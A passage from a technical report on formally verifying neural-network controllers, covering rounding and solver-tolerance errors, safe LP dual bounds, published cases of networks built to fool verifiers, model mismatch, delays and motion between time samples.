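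| Branch and bound on the loop (CLIPPER) | nonlinear | ReLU, tanh or sigmoid | 6 states, 50 steps, under 1 second |
| CROWN in Taylor models (DiffReach) | nonlinear, discrete or continuous | any that CROWN can bound | 12-state quadrotor; many sets became infinite on long runs |
| Hybrid zonotopes | linear, or a small ReLU network | ReLU | 2 states, 15 neurons, 5 steps |
| BernBRS | linear approximation | polynomial activations | 17 states, 20 steps, valid only for the approximation |

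An exact encoding is practical for a small ReLU policy over a few steps, and it avoids looseness from the policy. For four to six states and a few hundred neurons, CLIPPER has the strongest results among the methods that use CROWN-style bounds, though CORA is sometimes faster and tighter. There is much less evidence at 12 states, and none of the six tools in the 2025 competition comparison could certify the quadrotor.

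## What the guarantee assumes

The methods in this report prove that the system's state at each of the first N time steps lies in the set computed for that step, provided that the system starts in the assumed set, follows the equations of motion to within the stated disturbance, and applies the exact output of π. Software doesn't fully establish this guarantee, because both the verifier and the deployed network round their numbers. The real vehicle can also violate these conditions.

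### Rounding and solver tolerances

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. The result can therefore depend on the order of operations. In double precision, 10²⁰ + 5 − 10²⁰ evaluated from left to right gives 0, but 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 5 gives 5.

Linear-programming solvers also work to a tolerance, often around 10⁻⁶. If a solver stops slightly short of the optimum, the minimum it reports is slightly too high and is not a valid lower bound on u. Wrongly reporting a problem as infeasible can be worse, because backward analysis discards whole pieces of a box on that basis.

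Neumaier and Shcherbina proposed a remedy in 2004, which Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues review in *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima of Linear Programs*. It doesn't require trusting the solver's answer. Suppose the program minimises d·y subject to Gy ≥ g, where y lists all the variables and each yⱼ lies between pⱼ and qⱼ. Take the solver's approximate dual solution, replace any negative weights with 0, and call the result λ. Because λ·(Gy − g) can't be negative,

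d·y ≥ λ·g + r·y ≥ λ·g + Σⱼ min(rⱼpⱼ, rⱼqⱼ), where r = d − Gᵀλ.

The list r contains what the weights did not cancel. A poor dual solution makes r larger and the bound looser, but the bound is still valid.

In the one-dimensional example, the lower LP bound on u = h₁ − h₂ over [−2, 2] is −1.5. The exact dual solution gives weight 0.75 to h₁ ≥ x, 0.25 to h₁ ≥ 0, and 1 to h₂ ≤ 0.75x + 1.5. Suppose the solver returns 0.74 instead of 0.75. Adding the weighted inequalities gives

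0.99h₁ − h₂ ≥ −0.01x − 1.5,

and adding the missing 0.01h₁ to both sides gives

h₁ − h₂ ≥ 0.01h₁ − 0.01x − 1.5 ≥ 0 − 0.02 − 1.5 = −1.52.

The last step uses only h₁ ≥ 0 and x ≤ 2. An error of 0.01 in the dual solution therefore loosens the bound by 0.02, and an error of 10⁻⁹ would loosen it by about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The software must round this final calculation downward.

The same formula can check a result of "infeasible". With d = 0, the left side is 0, so a positive right side proves that no values satisfy the constraints.

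The correction takes little computation when every variable has finite limits, which the box and the pre-activation bounds provide here. Keil, in *Verified Linear Programming*, estimates that it takes on the order of n² operations. It is also easy to get wrong: Guilbeau and colleagues found sign errors in two of the published 2004 formulas, which some 30 later papers had cited without reporting the errors. On a small portfolio problem with a true minimum of −18,000, the misprinted formula gave a "lower bound" of about −3,023, while the corrected one gave −18,963.

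A safe dual bound is valid only for the program as written, so the triangles must also be correct. With l = −1 and m = 2, the upper edge has a slope of 2/3, which a computer can't store exactly. Rounding it the wrong way cuts off part of the ReLU's graph. The usual precaution is directed rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Back-substitution also needs directed rounding, although it has no solver tolerance to correct for.

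Mixed-integer programs are more vulnerable to rounding error than linear programs. GAMS's *Rounding Problems in MIPs* includes a small program from Neumaier and Shcherbina that many solvers get wrong. The program has exactly one feasible point. The GAMS document recommends tight upper limits on the integer variables. *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis in a Numerically Exact MIP Solver* (2024) describes a solver free of rounding error and reports techniques that made it 23% faster on a standard test set.

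### Networks that passed verification and misbehaved

Researchers have built networks and inputs for which rounding makes a verifier's answer false. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked MIPVerify, an exact verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They dimmed images until MIPVerify could only just certify them, then searched the certified region for an image that the network misclassified when actually run. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases across two image datasets and five ways of running the network. A fast convolution algorithm with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82, more than any other method.

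CROWN avoided false certifications in this test because its bounds were too loose to certify any of the dimmed digits, although it certified 29 of the 32 handwritten originals. Jia and Rinard then designed a network to make CROWN fail. In exact arithmetic, one of the network's neurons always stays just below its switching point. CROWN proved that this neuron was off, but rounding switched it on in all five implementations.

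In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) produced a much larger error. Their network has a neuron that calculates ω − ω + 1, with ω at least 2⁵⁴. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1, but a solver that adds in another order gets 0. They used this neuron as a hidden switch in a digit classifier, so that the classifier changes its answer whenever the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05. Permitted changes could fool this classifier on 100% of test images, but MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as without the switch.

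MIPVerify also gave wrong results on the simpler network, which contained only the switch, with all three solvers tested (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK). Other verifiers were run, untuned, on the altered classifier.

| Verifier | Result on the altered classifier |
|---|---|
| Neurify | "safe" for all 1,000 images |
| nnenum | "safe" for 180 of 980 images, undecided on the rest |
| RefinePoly | "safe" for 33 of 980 images, undecided on the rest |

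ReluVal, the verifier that worked well on the mountain car, couldn't process this classifier but gave the right answer on the simpler network. Zombori and colleagues still found signs that ReluVal's rounding was not fully reliable.

Zombori and colleagues propose a repair that changes every weight at random by about one part in a billion. The two huge terms then no longer cancel, so either the switch stops working or the verifier can detect it. When the switch still worked, MIPVerify found the problem on 98.3% of the test images. The repair targets only this attack, and they expect others are possible.

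More recent work suggests that the problem persists. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a July 2026 workshop paper, Tsao and Talbot ran several verifiers on nine small problems with known answers. They switched off the counterexample searches that normally run alongside the proofs. α,β-CROWN then certified two unsafe networks on a CPU and one on a GPU, and the GPU version of PyRAT certified two unsafe networks. α,β-CROWN had made no mistakes on the full set of these problems in the 2025 competition, where the searches were on. Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to rounding, though their test doesn't rule out other bugs. This matters for reachability because an analysis that only computes bounds has no counterexample search to catch a mistake.

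PyRAT's CPU version uses directed rounding and made no errors, but it solved only one of the nine problems in the five minutes allowed for each. Tsao and Talbot's own tool, JET, rounds safely on a GPU and solved two.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports false certificates even from a verifier that does no rounding, because the network itself still rounds. For three ordinarily trained image classifiers, they appeared only when the permitted change to the image was tiny, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. An attacker who controls the weights can also cause them at the standard setting. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer, which left large rounding errors. The real software then misclassified a permitted variation of 24 of the 9,549 test digits certified at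 that setting. A similar change to a classifier of colour photographs produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9%.

Murray's repair is to bound how far the rounded output can differ from the exact one, and to demand that much extra margin. The idea carries over to a controller. If the difference is at most e throughout the box, the constraint becomes

Φx + β − e ≤ u ≤ Ψx + α + e.

For an ordinarily trained controller, e will usually be far smaller than the looseness already in the bounds, but a controller from an untrusted supplier needs a proven value of e.

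Verifying the program code directly would avoid this extra term, but the tools aren't ready. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, ran eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, 11% of the verdicts were correct, 3% were wrong, and the rest were inconclusive. Another option is to deploy a network that uses only integers. Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, encode the exact arithmetic of such networks as a mixed-integer program.

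### When the vehicle differs from the model

The linear programs can account for errors in the equations of motion by treating them as a bounded disturbance. Suppose the cart's model leaves out a drag force that changes the next velocity by up to 0.02v². If the speed never exceeds 1, a disturbance between −0.02 and 0.02 accounts for the missing drag. The engineer has to establish this disturbance bound for every speed in the range, since measurements at a few speeds only suggest it. The analysis also has to confirm that the speed never exceeds 1.

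How much a disturbance widens the bounds depends on whether the steps are analysed jointly or one at a time. Suppose the cart follows the exact policy u = −0.5p − v, and a disturbance moves each state variable by up to 0.01 per step. A joint analysis shows that the disturbances never shift the position by more than about 0.034 in total, because the controller keeps correcting them. Analysing one step at a time widens the boxes by about 0.012 on each side per step, which adds 1.2 after 100 steps.

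The true state must also start in the assumed box. If an estimator supplies the box, the proof does not cover cases where the estimator is wrong. A wider box covers more of these cases but loosens the bounds. The linear programs allow for sensor noise at later steps. If the analysis relies on an operating region, a forward analysis can show that the system stays inside it.

Delays can make a safe controller unsafe. In the one-dimensional example, a system that starts at 0.5 moves to −0.5 and then to −1, where it stops. If each command is based on the state one step earlier, the system goes from −0.5 to −1.5 and then to −2. The delay therefore makes the system hit an obstacle between −2 and −1.5 that it would otherwise avoid.

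A program can represent a known delay exactly by keeping the previous state as an extra set of variables:

x₂ = Ax₁ + Bπ(x₀) + c

Modelling a one-step delay doubles the number of state variables, because the previous state x₀ must be kept alongside the current state x₁. The policy's bounds must then hold over the box for x₀. If the delay could be either zero or one step, the constraint on u has to cover both π(x₀) and π(x₁), which loosens it most when the state is changing quickly. The proof doesn't cover an unmodelled delay, and even a modelled one can make the proof fail, as in Julian and Kochenderfer's aircraft study.

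A discrete-time proof also leaves out what happens between time steps. Suppose there is a wall at position 0, and the cart starts at 0.2 with velocity −1 and acceleration 2. One second later it is at 0.2 again, so both sampled positions are clear of the wall. Halfway through, it was at

0.2 − 0.5 + 0.25 = −0.05,

which is inside the wall.

A safety margin can account for motion between samples. If the acceleration never exceeds a_max, then during a step of length δ the cart strays at most a_max·δ²/8 from the straight line between its two sampled positions. Here that bound is 0.25, so the analysis should treat every position below 0.25 as a collision, which would flag the cart at 0.2. Halving the time step cuts the margin to a quarter but doubles the number of steps. For a small obstacle, the analysis must also check the space between consecutive sets, because a fast robot could pass through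 the obstacle in one step. Tools that enclose continuous motion, such as DiffReach, cover the motion between samples directly.

A proof for N steps doesn't cover step N + 1 unless the sets show that the system can't leave a safe region. In the one-dimensional example, the set after one step, [−2, 1], lies inside the starting set, [−2, 2]. Every later set must also lie inside [−2, 2], so checking one step is enough for all time. This argument can fail when the bounds are loose. With the constant LP bounds, the set after one step is [−3.5, 2.5], which doesn't fit inside the starting set.

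A disturbance can make the guarantee false. The example policy outputs 0 below −1, so a steady push of 0.1 per step to the left would move the system left without limit, and a tighter analysis could not restore the guarantee.

### What a failed certificate means

When a sound analysis fails to certify a system, either the system can violate the property or the bounds are too loose to rule it out. The solver's solution usually includes a starting state and the control inputs that appear to cause the collision, so the engineer can investigate by running the real policy from that state.

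In the one-dimensional example with an obstacle from −4 to −2.5, the constant LP bounds allow u = −1.5 at x = −2, which would move the system to −3.5, inside the obstacle. The real policy outputs 0 at −2, so the system stays there and the alarm is false for that state. The program's control input differs from the policy's by 1.5, so splitting the box or using an affine constraint is a sensible next step.

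With an obstacle from 2.9 to 3.1, the policy with the narrow spike from the start of the report is unsafe, because it takes the system from 1.005 to 3.005. Tighter bounds therefore could not certify it.

If the simulation misses the obstacle, a trajectory from another state in the box might still hit it. JET therefore splits the box repeatedly and runs the network at the centre of each piece. It reports "unsafe" if one of these runs violates the property and "safe" if it can rule out a violation in every piece. If the only undecided pieces left are no wider than 10⁻⁶, it reports "unknown".

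The simulation should use the same arithmetic as the deployed controller, since a near miss in exact arithmetic can be a collision after rounding. It should also include the disturbances from the solver's solution. A collision that requires the worst permitted wind at every step proves that the modelled system is unsafe, but the engineer still has to decide whether the real vehicle could meet that wind or the assumed limits are too wide.
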